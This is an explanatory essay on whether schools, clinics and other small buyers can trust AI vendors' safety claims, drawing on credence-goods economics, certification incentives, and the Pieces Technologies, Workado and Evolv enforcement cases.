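# Can schools, clinics and other small deployers trust AI vendors' own safety claims?

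## Why a school or clinic cannot easily check a safety claim

Companies that sell artificial intelligence (AI) to schools, clinics and other small organisations make many safety claims in brochures, technical documents and certificates, but the buyers seldom have the staff or access to check them. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI product it did not build, and a vendor is the company that sells the product. The vendor often builds on a model trained by another company, the model developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Since the 1970s, economists have studied whether buyers can trust what sellers tell them, mostly in relation to cars, doctors and repair shops.

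A clinic with four doctors might want an AI note-taker, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the entry for the patient's record. The vendor might promise that the notes are 98% accurate, that it deletes recordings within a day and never trains on them, and that practising clinicians have tested the product. A school looking for a tutoring chatbot might read that the product blocks harmful content, keeps pupils' data private and has gone through "rigorous safety testing". Most such statements are self-attestations, which a seller makes about its own product and nobody independent has checked.

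Even precise claims can be hard to interpret. A claim of 98% accuracy for clinical notes could refer to words or to clinical facts. The difference matters because a note can have every word right except the "no" in "no allergy to penicillin". If the clinic asks for evidence, the vendor may hand over a system card, the report in which a model developer describes a model's tests, risks and safeguards. The card covers the model, but the model developer will not normally have tested the instructions, filters and data storage that the vendor has added.

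### What a buyer can judge, and when

Economists sort goods by when a buyer can judge their quality. In 1970 Phillip Nelson separated search goods, such as clothes, which a buyer can inspect before paying, from experience goods, such as wine, which a buyer can judge only after tasting. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality a buyer cannot reliably judge even after use. One of their examples was car repair, because an owner whose car runs again still cannot tell whether it needed the new part.

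An AI product has qualities of all three kinds. The clinic can find out before signing what the note-taker costs and whether it works with the clinic's record system. The doctors will know within a week or two whether it saves them time and whether its notes read well, and they will catch obvious mistakes. But they cannot learn from using it how often it drops a symptom that the patient mentioned in passing, because a doctor who has forgotten the remark will not notice that it is missing.

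Safety claims are even harder to check when errors are rare. Suppose that one note in a thousand contains a dangerous error. If the clinic compares 100 notes with the recordings, it has about a 90% chance of finding no such error. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, it would need to compare about 3,000 notes, which is what the whole clinic produces in six weeks at 25 patients per doctor per day. Some failures also surface late or never. A wrong entry about a drug may harm a patient a year later, and a family whose child's data has leaked can rarely trace the leak to one supplier. At the school, the chatbot's worst answer may come in a conversation that no teacher reads. The vendor can also change the underlying model next month, and the clinic's check of 3,000 notes would then apply to a product it no longer uses.

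*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) distinguishes two uses of the term "credence good". In the first, customers do not know what they need, but they can see whether their problem has gone away. In the second, customers know what they want but cannot see whether they got it. Dolphin-friendly tuna is the usual example. AI safety claims belong mostly to the second kind, because a school knows it wants a chatbot that will not encourage self-harm but cannot see whether it has one. Most research on how to repair such markets uses the first, easier kind.

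Whether a product is a credence good also depends on the buyer. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, point out that a customer who can make the diagnosis alone may have no credence problem. They cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. Unlike a four-doctor clinic, a large hospital group with its own data scientists is in something like the doctor's position when it buys AI.

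### How bad products can drive out good ones

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed that a market can collapse when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. ("Lemon" is American slang for a bad car.) Imagine used cars whose quality runs evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at exactly its quality, and a buyer would value the same car at one and a half times its quality, so both would gain from the sale of any car. But buyers see only the price. At a price of 1, the owners of cars better than 1 keep them, and the cars left on offer have an average quality of 0.5. A buyer values the average car at 0.75, so will not pay 1. If the price falls to 0.6, more owners keep their cars, the average quality drops to 0.3, and buyers will pay only 0.45. At any price, the average car on offer is worth only three quarters of that price to a buyer, so nobody trades.

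The same thing happens in insurance, where it is called adverse selection. Akerlof used it to explain why Americans over 65 had such trouble buying medical insurance. When an insurer raises its premium, the healthy drop out first, so the remaining customers cost more to insure and the premium has to rise again. Similarly, a label or certificate that is easy to get tends to attract the sellers who most need to look better than they are.

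A similar spiral could occur when schools buy chatbots. One vendor might spend a year testing its product on pupils' questions about self-harm, while its rival only writes "rigorously tested" on its website. If schools cannot tell the two apart, both vendors get the same price, the careful one has higher costs, and much of the benefit of its care goes to the reputation of chatbots in general. Akerlof counted honest sellers' lost market among the costs of dishonesty, along with the money that cheated buyers lose. His model assumes that sellers know the quality of what they sell, but an AI vendor may not know how often its product fails. In that case, outside testers have to discover the quality as well as disclose it.

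Akerlof listed several institutions that counteract the effects of uncertainty about quality, including guarantees, brand names and professional licensing. A guarantee moves the risk to the seller. Customers disappointed by a brand can retaliate by no longer buying anything it sells. They can only do this if they notice that the product is bad, so brand names protect people buying wine better than people relying on safety claims.

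### When such markets work anyway

Many markets for expert services work, and Dulleck and Kerschbamer asked under what conditions an expert seller has no reason to cheat. They distinguished three kinds of cheating. Undertreatment is providing the cheap service when the customer needs the expensive one. Overtreatment is providing the expensive service when the customer doesn't need it. Overcharging is billing for the expensive service and providing the cheap one. A chatbot vendor undertreats if it knows that young pupils need human review of alarming conversations but supplies only a list of banned words. If it also bills for human review, it overcharges.

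In their model, the market removes the seller's incentive to cheat if customers have the same needs, each customer stays with one expert for both diagnosis and treatment, and either liability or verifiability holds. Liability means the seller cannot supply a service too weak for the customer's problem. Verifiability means the customer can confirm which service the seller supplied, though not whether it was the right one. The paper opens with an everyday way to get verifiability, which is to ask the mechanic to put the old part in the boot.

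Each rule works through prices. Under verifiability, customers can see from a garage's price list which repairs earn it the most. If a new cooler earns the mechanic more than a new gasket, they expect to be sold coolers. Garages therefore do best by earning the same margin on every repair, which leaves the mechanic no reason to recommend the wrong one. Under liability, the mechanic has to get the car running, whichever repair it needs, and ends up charging one price for all repairs, so needless work only adds to the mechanic's own costs. In theory, the two rules work equally well.

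Field studies leave little doubt that sellers cheat when neither rule binds them. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020), in *Credence goods in the literature*, review fifteen years of such work. In one study, 50 of 180 Swiss dentists recommended treatment to a patient who needed none, and they did so more often when the patient seemed poorer. In another, about 45% of taxi drivers took at least a short detour, and 11% charged more than the distance warranted. AI vendors have less occasion to sell customers too much, but these studies do show that ordinary, licensed professionals exploit what their customers cannot see.

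### Liability against proof of delivery

Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter tested the two rules in a laboratory with 936 students. The students played in groups of eight, four as sellers and four as buyers, for 16 rounds. In each round, a buyer was equally likely to need the cheap service, which cost the seller 2 points to provide, or the expensive one, which cost 6. A service was worth 10 points to the buyer if it solved the buyer's problem and nothing if it did not. Anyone who did not trade received 1.6 points. Sellers posted their prices first, and only the seller learned which service the buyer needed.

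With neither rule, theory predicted no trade. A selfish seller would always supply the cheap service and charge the high price. The buyer could then expect the 10 points only half the time, an average of 5, and should refuse any price above 3. At a price of 3 the seller would make 1 point, less than the 1.6 from staying out. Either rule on its own should have restored full trade. The results below are from the basic version of the game, where a computer paired strangers at random in every round.

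| Rule binding the seller | Buyers who traded | Possible gains achieved | Undertreatment of buyers who needed the expensive service |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 18% | 53% |
| Verifiability only | 50% | 16% | 60% |
| Liability only | 82% | 84% | impossible by design |
| Both | 82% | 81% | impossible by design |

Verifiability made almost no difference. The theory relied on sellers setting prices that earned them the same profit on either service, but they did so in only about 4% of cases. They nearly always set prices that made the cheap service more profitable. Buyers could confirm that they had received the cheap service, but in many cases it did not solve their problem. Dulleck and colleagues withdrew the advice about the old part in the boot, which they now judged to be practically no help. Without liability, the average buyer earned about 1 point a round and would have earned more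 by not buying.

Reputation and competition, two other remedies a school might hope for, also failed to reduce undertreatment. When buyers could recognise a seller from earlier rounds, trade without any rule rose from 45% to 63%, so a good name mainly brought sellers more customers. Competition between sellers cut prices sharply, but without liability the market still realised less than half of the possible gains, even with verifiability and reputation added. With no rule to make them, 27% of sellers still gave every buyer the right service in all 16 rounds, but buyers had no way to identify them.

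The 84% may not carry over to a real clinic, because the experiment's software enforced liability by preventing sellers from supplying an insufficient service. A real clinic would have to discover the failure, prove it and win a claim. Dulleck and colleagues note that strict liability is hard to impose, partly because a court must be able to verify the outcome and partly because the outcome often depends on the customer's conduct too. Both problems are acute with AI. The vendor of a note-taker, for example, can answer that the doctor signed the note. The students in the experiment also saw their own results after every round, and those who had just been undertreated were much less likely to trade in the next one (32%, against 57% after a satisfactory service). A school that never hears of its chatbot's failures can't respond in this way. Still, the experiment supports the narrower conclusion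 that a vendor's proof that it carried out some procedure protects the buyer much less than an enforceable duty to make good the result. A contract that limits the vendor's liability to a year's subscription removes most of that duty.

### Who does the checking

If a deployer cannot judge a product or count on compensation, someone else might judge the product for it. Standards bodies classify assessments by who carries them out. In a first-party assessment, the seller examines its own product, and a self-attestation is its public statement of the result. In a second-party assessment, the buyer or someone acting for the buyer examines the product, as when a hospital group sends its own engineers to a supplier. In a third-party assessment, the examiner is independent of both. An assessor is any outside party that tests, audits, evaluates or certifies, and a certification is an assessor's statement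 that a product or company meets a set standard.

A company very often chooses and pays its own "third-party" assessor, an arrangement known as seller-pays. This creates a risk of auditor capture, in which the assessor drifts towards the interests of the company that pays it. There is good experimental evidence of this from pollution control.

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a federal agency that advises on technology policy, holds in *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024) that AI companies "should be responsible for proving that those systems perform as claimed". The agency thought voluntary certification could help buyers if it is rigorous and independent enough. It thought compulsory certification of every AI system impractical, and it noted the worry that licensing would protect the large companies already in the market. Outside checks are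 still scarce. *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance*, from Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and campaign groups, reports that companies underuse independent assessment and that assessors often struggle to get access to the systems and documents they need. It expects demand to come from regulation, liability or market expectations, though a single school adds little to any of these.

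Even an honest, competent assessor may tell buyers very little. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information revelation and certification intermediaries*, studied a certifier that has no competitors, never lies, and decides how much of what it learns to publish. In a class of such markets, the certifier profits most by revealing only whether a product meets some minimal standard.

A certifier can earn more from a vague seal than from publishing exact values, as a small example shows. Three vendors sell chatbots worth $1,000, $5,000 and $9,000 a year to a school, and schools assume that any product without a certificate is the worst one. Suppose first that the certifier publishes the exact value of each product it examines and charges every vendor the same fee. The certificate raises the best vendor's price by $8,000 and the middle vendor's by $4,000, but it does nothing for the worst. The certifier can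 earn nearly $8,000, either by charging two vendors just under $4,000 each or by charging one just under $8,000. Now suppose that it sets a standard all three can meet and gives each the same "approved" seal. Schools learn nothing from the seal, so they pay the average value, $5,000. Without the seal any vendor would get only $1,000, so all three will pay just under $4,000 for it, and the certifier earns nearly $12,000.

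A rival certifier can upset this. The best vendor keeps little more than $1,000 after paying the fee, so it would pay a rival $2,000 for a certificate showing that its product is worth $9,000. Lizzeri found that competition among truthful certifiers can lead to full disclosure. But if vendors can shop around for a lenient assessor, competition may have the opposite effect.

How an assessor charges also affects how much a deployer can learn from its certificate. *On the (Ir)Relevance of Fee Structures in Certification* (Pollrich and Strausz, 2023) shows that a certifier able to charge more for a better result can publish everything and still earn the maximum profit. In the example, it would charge the best vendor $8,000 and the middle one $4,000. But a fee that rises with the grade tempts the certifier to give products better grades than they deserve. Regulators made this criticism of credit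 rating agencies after the financial crisis of 2007–09 and proposed a flat fee paid in advance. In the paper's model, which leaves out grade inflation, a flat fee makes a profit-maximising certifier publish less. A deployer may therefore have to choose between a detailed certificate from an assessor with a motive to inflate grades and a vague one from an assessor without that motive. Some product-safety certifiers already routinely withhold detail. *Coarse Grades* (Harbaugh and Rasmusen, 2018) notes that certifiers such as Underwriters Laboratories, the American product tester, give a pass or fail and typically keep the exact test results confidential.

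### What a seal is worth

How much a pass-or-fail seal should reassure a buyer depends on how many unsafe products also get one. Suppose, using figures invented for illustration, that 80 of the 100 products on the market are safe and that 90% of the safe ones (72) carry a seal. If the assessor is lax and also gives seals to 70% of the 20 unsafe products (14), a school that picks a sealed product has a 72 in 86 chance of getting a safe one, or about 84%. Without a seal to go by, its chance would be 80%. If the assessor is strict and gives seals to only 10% of the unsafe products (2), the chance that a sealed product is safe rises to about 97%.

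In both cases, the seal looks the same on the vendor's website and 90% of safe products pass, a figure an assessor might more readily advertise. The cases differ in how often unsafe products pass, and a buyer can learn that only if someone tests sealed products again and publishes the failures.

Under the lax assessor, 14 products have no seal, and 8 of them (57%) are safe. Under the strict one, 26 have no seal, and 8 of them (31%) are safe. Stahl and Strausz (2017) argue more generally that when sellers buy the certification, a missing certificate suggests that the seller has something to hide, whereas when buyers pay for it, they can infer nothing from its absence. A missing seal is a warning sign only if most good sellers would seek one. For a new kind of AI product, with a new certificate that few vendors have heard of, a missing seal may mean only that the vendor is small or has not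 yet applied.

Products with a safety seal can even be less likely to be safe than products picked at random. Suppose that 80 of 100 products are safe, but half of the makers of safe products do not apply for the seal, perhaps because they already have a good name, while 70% of the unsafe products obtain it. Then 40 safe products and 14 unsafe ones carry the seal, and a school that insists on it has a 74% chance of getting a safe product, compared with 80% if it picked at random. This is adverse selection, and it has happened with a privacy seal for websites.

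## A hospital AI company's published error rate

A buyer learns from a seal only that a product passed, but some vendors advertise an error rate. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company that sells AI software to hospitals, claimed a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. A hallucination is a false or misleading statement that an AI model produces. In September 2024, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton announced that figures like this were "likely inaccurate" and that Pieces had signed an agreement about its future advertising. The law firm Manatt, in *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company*, called the agreement the first settlement by a state attorney general over deceptive marketing of AI software.

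### What Pieces sold and what it claimed

Pieces' main product was a "working summary" of about 100 words on a patient's time in hospital, which the software wrote directly into the electronic health record. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Children's Health Among Participants in Pieces' $25M Funding Round* (2024), doctors, nurses and case managers used it when handing over patients and planning discharges. Staff at a handover often have no time to open the full record, so they may act on an error in the summary before anyone notices it.

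In August 2023 Pieces Technologies (2023) announced that it had produced a million summaries for more than 72,000 patients. It gave its hallucination rate as "<.001" and its "severe hallucination rate" as under 0.1%, both of which mean fewer than 1 in 1,000. Texas later examined the company's claims of a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000. These two rates are also equivalent, but they are a hundred times lower than the 2023 figure. The software may have improved that much, and the chief executive had said in 2023 that it was on track for fewer than 1 error in a million summaries. But a hospital that saw both figures could not have told whether the software had improved, the company had narrowed its definition of "severe", or someone had misplaced a percent sign.

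By September 2024 the company had produced 5.4 million summaries. About 5,400 of them would contain a severe error at a rate of 1 in 1,000, compared with 54 at 1 in 100,000.

Pieces also said that it guaranteed its low rate by contract, through a programme called SafeRead. This seems similar to the liability rule that restored trade in the experiment by Dulleck and colleagues, but a hospital could claim on the guarantee only if someone counted the severe errors, and Pieces had designed the system for counting them.

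The customers included at least four major Texas hospitals, which were neither small nor naive buyers. Children's Health, a Dallas hospital system for children, had also invested in the company, joining a $25 million funding round that Pieces Technologies (2024) announced eight days before Paxton announced the agreement.

### The agreement and the denial

In its 2024 press release, Texas Attorney General Paxton's office first reported finding that Pieces had made deceptive claims about accuracy and so put the public interest at risk. Later in the release, it was less certain, saying it had found that the metrics were "likely inaccurate" and "may have deceived hospitals". It published no error rate of its own. A Pieces spokesperson told the trade publication Healthcare Dive that the investigation had included an interview and extensive paperwork on the company's classification system, metrics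 and calculations. The attorney general's office did not answer Healthcare Dive's question about how it had investigated. Neither side reported that the state had checked a fresh sample of summaries against patients' records.

The agreement was an assurance of voluntary compliance, a written promise that the state can accept from a company and file with a court. For five years, Pieces must define any accuracy metric it advertises and explain how it calculated it. It must also tell current and future customers in writing about the data and models behind its products, their intended uses, and their known or reasonably knowable risks. The law firm WilmerHale, in *Texas Attorney General's Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims*, adds that the company may not hide financial ties with people who endorse its products. This rule is sensible because a hospital that endorses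 a product can also be a shareholder in the company that sells it.

Pieces paid nothing. Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm over False Claims* (2024) notes that Texas law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, and the state can also require refunds as a condition of accepting an assurance. The state would have more leverage if Pieces broke its promises. Manatt explains that a breach would be prima facie evidence of a violation of the consumer protection law, so a court would accept it as proof unless Pieces rebutted it.

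Pieces denied any wrongdoing and stood by its hallucination rate. Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024) reports the company's objections to the press release. Pieces said that the agreement did not mention the safety of its products and dealt only with how it reported hallucination rates, and that there was no evidence the public interest had ever been at risk. It added that the industry had no common system for classifying hallucinations in summaries of hospital care, so it had spent several years building its own.

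On the first point Pieces was partly right, because the dispute was about advertised metrics and the state named no injured patient. But the agreement also requires the company to warn customers of risks to patients, including physical injury from inaccurate output, and accuracy is hard to separate from safety in a product that doctors consult when treating people. The point about the missing industry standard counts against the advertisement, because without a common scale a hospital could not know what "less than 1 per 100,000" meant unless Pieces explained it.

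### What the rate counted

A hospital would first need to know what Pieces meant by "severe". *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, a study at a Japanese hospital, defines a major error as one that affects diagnosis or management, and a minor error as one with no direct effect on them. By that definition, 10 of the 19 hallucinations in its AI-drafted summaries were major. If the researchers had counted only errors likely to kill a patient as major, the same summaries might have had no major errors.

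Doctors can also disagree about a single case. Stanford University (2026) reported a pilot in which physicians gave feedback on 100 AI-drafted discharge summaries. One physician thought a summary could cause moderate harm because it said the patient had moved from intravenous to oral antibiotics, but omitted that the patient had already finished the treatment course and was taking the oral drug to prevent an unrelated condition. Independent reviewers decided that the summary posed no risk. At the rate Pieces advertised, 300,000 summaries would contain at most about three severe errors, so one such disagreement could change the result by a third.

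A published error rate also depends on which errors the vendor counts. A hallucination rate, for example, would not include a summary whose only error is leaving out a penicillin allergy. In the Stanford pilot, only 2% of summaries had hallucinations, but 25% had omissions and 20% had inaccuracies. The pilot used different software, so these percentages cannot be applied to Pieces, but they show that software can rarely hallucinate and still often make other mistakes.

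Doctors read only some of the summaries that Pieces checked. A company spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that the system picked summaries at random, and a second AI program, which Pieces called "adversarial", compared them with the medical record and flagged any that might contain a severe hallucination. A physician then reviewed the flagged summaries and corrected them. The physician would never see an error that the second program missed. If 100,000 summaries contained ten severe errors and the program flagged only one, the physician would find one, and the company could report a rate of 1 in 100,000 in good faith.

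The error rate also depends on the denominator. Suppose Pieces screened 100,000 of the million summaries it had produced and found five severe errors. The rate would be 5 in 100,000. Dividing the same five errors by all million summaries would give a rate ten times lower, although nobody had checked the other 900,000.

### How much reading a rate of 1 in 100,000 requires

Even with a clear definition and perfect readers, very low rates take a lot of evidence. Suppose that a product makes a severe error in a proportion *p* of its summaries, and that errors occur independently of one another. The chance that one summary is free of severe errors is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* summaries are all free of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If readers find no errors in *n* summaries, the usual 95% upper limit for *p* is the value at which such a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

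(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3.0. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *np* is about 3 and *p* is about 3/*n*. This result, called the rule of three, is why the clinic in the earlier example needed about 3,000 notes to look for an error that occurs once in a thousand.

Drug safety researchers use the rule when a trial records no cases of a side effect. If none of 300 patients has a stroke, the true risk could still be as high as 1 in 100. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to summarising research on the harms of treatments, advises researchers who report "zero events" to say how thoroughly they looked.

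To support a rate of 1 in 100,000, experts would have to read about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. At five minutes each, that would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work for one doctor. If they found one severe error, they would need about 474,000 summaries to support the same claim. The 2023 claim of fewer than 1 in 1,000 would have needed 3,000 summaries with no severe errors, or 250 hours of reading. The chief executive's goal of 1 in a million would need 3 million such summaries.

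Five minutes may be optimistic, since the reader has to compare the summary with the patient's record. In a study by the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Mendel, reported by Clinical Trials Arena, a trained clinician took 92 minutes on average to label one AI-generated summary. At that speed, 300,000 summaries would take 460,000 hours. Mendel has its own hallucination detector, so it has a commercial interest in showing that human checking is slow, and a 100-word summary is probably quicker to check than a longer one. Still, any hospital is unlikely to do this work itself, and a four-doctor clinic certainly could not.

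Screening with a second AI program, as Pieces did, is a reasonable way to reduce the number of summaries doctors must read, provided that someone measures what the program misses. Testers can do this by planting errors. If they insert 300 severe errors into real summaries and the program flags every one, the rule of three implies that it misses no more than about 1% of errors of that kind. The company could then run the program over slightly more than 300,000 summaries and have doctors read only those it flags. If it flagged 1% of them, the doctors would have about 3,000 to read. However, testers can plant only errors they have thought of, and the two AI programs may miss the same kinds of error. In its reply to the press release, Pieces did not say how many summaries its doctors had read or how many errors its screening program missed, two numbers that would have let a hospital begin to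 judge the claim.

### Workado's 98% accurate detector

In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, brought a case that was easier to prove. Workado, formerly called Content at Scale AI, sold a tool that was supposed to detect whether a person or an AI had written a text. From at least November 2022 until June 2024 it advertised an accuracy of 98% or 98.3%. It aimed the tool mainly at marketers and other writers, including students, and mentioned in its advertisements that AI detection could affect how professors grade essays. The FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, gives the example of a student wrongly accused of cheating.

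The FTC found that Workado had not built or trained the model in its detector. Students in Norway had made it for an undergraduate thesis and put it online for anyone to use. They trained it on abstracts of research papers, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, but Workado told customers that its detector was trained on blog posts, Wikipedia and essays. The students also published tests on non-academic text, in which the model's best overall accuracy was 74.5% and it recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written texts. Workado ran no tests of its own. It advertised the students' accuracy figure for academic text as if it applied to marketing copy and to the output of several AI systems that the students had not used in training.

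The FTC simplified these results when it announced the case, putting the tool's accuracy on general-purpose content at 53% and saying that it "did no better than a coin toss". But 53.2% is the share of AI-written texts that the model caught. If the students used equal numbers of human and AI texts, and both published figures come from the same test, the model wrongly flagged only about 4% of the human-written ones, whereas a coin toss would flag half. A teacher would want to know both what share of AI-written essays get through and what share of honest pupils face an accusation. The claimed accuracy of 98% was still far too high.

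The FTC had an advantage over Texas because the model's developers had already published test results that contradicted the advertisement. A school could in theory have looked them up, but it would first have had to find out which model Workado was using.

The FTC also did not have to prove that the 98% figure was false. It alleged that the claim was false or misleading, or that Workado lacked adequate evidence when it made the claim. Being able to act on a lack of evidence makes enforcement much more practical for rare errors. A regulator might need to check a huge number of summaries to disprove an error rate of 1 in 100,000, but it can ask for the vendor's evidence and see whether the vendor checked enough of them. The Texas agreement also bars Pieces from making unsubstantiated claims.

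### What enforcement does for a buyer

Enforcement came late in both cases. The FTC's order against Workado became final in August 2025, 14 months after the company stopped advertising the figure. Pieces produced about 4.4 million more summaries in the 13 months between its 2023 announcement and the Texas agreement. During those months, a hospital choosing software had only the company's word for the error rate.

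Regulators also need a reason to investigate. Customer complaints can provide one, but they work badly for credence goods, because a hospital that cannot see the errors does not know it has anything to complain about. The Texas case came out of a privacy and AI initiative that Paxton launched in June 2024, according to The HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*. Such a campaign could easily miss a small vendor with a dozen schools as customers.

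Neither company had to pay a fine or refund its customers. Workado had to email eligible customers a letter drafted by the FTC, which CyberScoop quoted: "The FTC says we didn't have proof to back up those claims." Workado must also keep its evidence, report to the FTC on its compliance, and post a description of the evidence within a day of making any new claim about how well its detectors work. Breaking a final order can cost up to $53,088 per violation. Serious financial penalties would therefore begin only with a second offence, so they are a weak deterrent to a vendor that regulators have not yet noticed.

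The agreement does not seem to have hurt Pieces much commercially. Seven months later, MetroHealth (2025), an Ohio health system, chose its software for both inpatients and outpatients. In September 2025 Smarter Technologies, which sells hospital billing software, bought Pieces and said customers had used its software to produce more than 10 million clinical documents. In the announcement, Smarter Technologies advertised quicker discharge summaries and an average of $2.5 million in extra annual revenue per 10,000 discharges, but gave no hallucination rate.

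That may be a coincidence, but the easiest way for Pieces to comply with the Texas agreement is to advertise no metrics, since it has to explain only the ones it advertises. Enforcement of this kind can remove a doubtful error rate without replacing it with a better one, leaving buyers with none. The agreement also requires Pieces to tell customers about known risks, which is more useful because it applies whether or not the company advertises a number.

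Pieces can also advertise an error rate without explaining how it calculated the figure, if it hires an independent auditor whose findings support the claim. The company would choose and pay that auditor. Evolv, which sells weapons scanners to schools, similarly paid for an outside test of its own product.

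## A school weapons scanner and the test its maker paid for

Evolv Technologies, a Massachusetts company, sells a scanner called Evolv Express that checks people for weapons as they enter a building. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) explains that visitors pass between two towers, which use low-frequency electromagnetic fields to detect the size, shape and composition of the objects they carry. Software then classifies each object. If one resembles a weapon, lights on the towers turn red and a tablet shows the guard where on the person to search. Traditional metal detectors usually require people to empty their pockets and go through in single file. Evolv promised that its software could tell a gun from a phone, so pupils could walk in together with their bags on.

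The FTC later said Evolv had told schools that its Express scanner would detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings, and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors because schools would need fewer guards. By November 2024 more than 800 schools in 40 states had it, and school systems made up half of Evolv's business. According to BBC News' *Manchester Arena's weapon scanning tech questioned*, Peter George, then Evolv's chief executive, said in 2021 that the company had signatures "for all the weapons that are out there".

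Staff would know within a few mornings whether laptops set off the alarm, but they would learn of a knife the scanner missed only if someone reported it or used it. According to Evolv's *Form 10-K*, the company's annual report to investors, most customers sign contracts they cannot cancel, typically for four years, so a school would usually find out about the laptops too late to back out.

### Who paid for the test and wrote the criteria

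An outside test could in principle have shown schools what Express missed. In March 2022 the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security (NCS4), part of the University of Southern Mississippi, published a white paper that gave Express an overall score of 2.84 out of 3. NCS4 runs "operational exercises", in which security professionals watch a product in use at a real event and rate it against a list of criteria. It publishes the results to help venues decide what to buy. Evolv promoted the paper as validation by a "fully independent third party".

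The university is a public body and must answer requests for its records. IPVM, a research firm that covers security equipment, used such requests to obtain more than 1,000 pages of emails and drafts. The university also released a longer, private version of the white paper to IPVM by mistake. IPVM's *NCS4's Secretly Paid-For, Manipulated Research Results* is the fullest account of these documents. IPVM writes as an accuser, and some of its conclusions about motive go beyond what the emails show. But BBC News also saw the documents, and Evolv did not dispute the findings in the private version.

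A draft service agreement named Evolv as the "sponsor" of the exercise, at a fixed price that two people familiar with the costs put at about $20,000. Evolv also sponsored at least two NCS4 lunches, at a listed price of $10,000 each. The NCS4 director in charge of the exercise took part in the sponsorship talks, which were still going on three weeks before the white paper came out. The paper mentioned none of this. The known payments total about $40,000, a small sum for a company that had raised $470 million when it went public the year before.

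Evolv also did much of the work on the test criteria. NCS4 emailed the company a template in July 2021, and Evolv returned a first draft three weeks later. In August the NCS4 director called the list "a bit on the short side" and suggested adding features that Evolv often showed in demonstrations. Evolv sent the final version the day before the test, which took place on 27 October 2021 at a stadium in Columbus, Ohio. (IPVM's article dates the test to 2022, but the white paper reporting it came out in March of that year.) IPVM found no email in which NCS4 objected to anything Evolv proposed.

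A vendor that helps write the test criteria can influence the result without anyone misreporting a number. The final criteria included whether users could see the scanner's settings, whether an email arrived after an alarm, and whether the tablet showed a red icon when it lost its connection. They set no minimum detection rate for knives, although IPVM notes that NCS4 typically sets one when it tests detection. The testers also did not try large harmless objects such as laptops and umbrellas. Many pupils carry laptops, unlike most stadium visitors, so a school could not use the test to estimate how often it would have to stop pupils.

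### A score of 1.3 for knives

The public white paper and the private report describe the same test. According to NBC Chicago's *FTC finds Evolv ‘made false claims,' ‘misrepresented' weapons detectors' capabilities*, the private one is about twice as long.

| | Public white paper | Private report |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 25 pages | 52 pages |
| Detection of iron and steel weapons | One average, 2.7 out of 3 | Eight separate scores |
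| Knives | No separate score | 1.3 out of 3, with 53% detected overall and some types never detected |
| Micro-compact pistols | No separate result | 92% detected |
| Evaluators' comments on knives | None | Detection "unreliable"; customers should have full transparency |

Testers got these results with the scanner at one of its highest sensitivity settings. The 53% is IPVM's figure for all the knives tested. BBC News reported that Express missed large knives 42% of the time in 24 walkthroughs, and NBC Chicago gave the matching detection rate of 58%. These figures may differ from IPVM's because they counted different knives. If Express caught 14 of 24, its true detection rate for large knives could be anywhere from about 39% to 76%. The test shows that schools should not rely on Express to find knives, but it was too small to show how many it would miss.

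The test was also too small to give much confidence in how reliably Express detects guns. Express missed micro-compact pistols on two walkthroughs and caught most other guns every time. By the rule of three, a scanner that catches a gun on 24 out of 24 walkthroughs could still miss it as often as one time in eight.

The poor result for knives hardly affected the overall score because each criterion counted equally. The icon for a lost connection, for example, had the same weight as the ability to find knives. If there were, say, 40 criteria, a scanner with full marks on 39 and zero for knives would still score more than 2.9 out of 3. NCS4 could therefore publish an accurate average that gave schools no way to tell that Express had trouble with knives.

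### Fourteen drafts

NCS4 sent Evolv a draft in December 2021. Richard Abraham, the Evolv vice-president who managed the exercise for the company, replied that "the results appear lower than expected". Over the next three months the two organisations went through at least 14 drafts.

In January 2022 Evolv sent a spreadsheet that called several scores "a bit low", and the next day it began editing the text with tracked changes. BBC News saw a version in which an Evolv employee had struck out the conclusion that the scanner did not consistently detect knives, a remark that it was "incapable of detecting every knife", and the score of 1.3. In February, Abraham changed "will" to "may" in a warning that umbrellas and similar items would cause false alerts. By then Evolv had split the report in two, with the full results in a private version that only Evolv could distribute.

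NCS4 refused at least one request. The day before publication, Evolv's chief marketing officer asked whether NCS4 could delete a score of 2.3 for the scanner's audible alarm, and NCS4 kept it. But Evolv had complained about another low rating, for a tool that estimates alarm rates at different sensitivity settings, and that rating became "N/A" in the published version. NCS4 said the evaluators had not seen enough of the tool to rate it, although all three had rated it in an earlier draft.

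### The replies from Evolv and NCS4

Evolv told IPVM that vendors routinely comment on drafts in these exercises, that it never asked NCS4 to change a score, and that individual evaluators approved every change to their comments. The email about the audible alarm contradicts the claim about scores, since deleting a score changes the published result. Evolv defended having two versions mainly on security grounds, arguing that a public account of the scanner's weak points would give attackers a blueprint. It offered the private report to current and prospective customers who signed a non-disclosure agreement.

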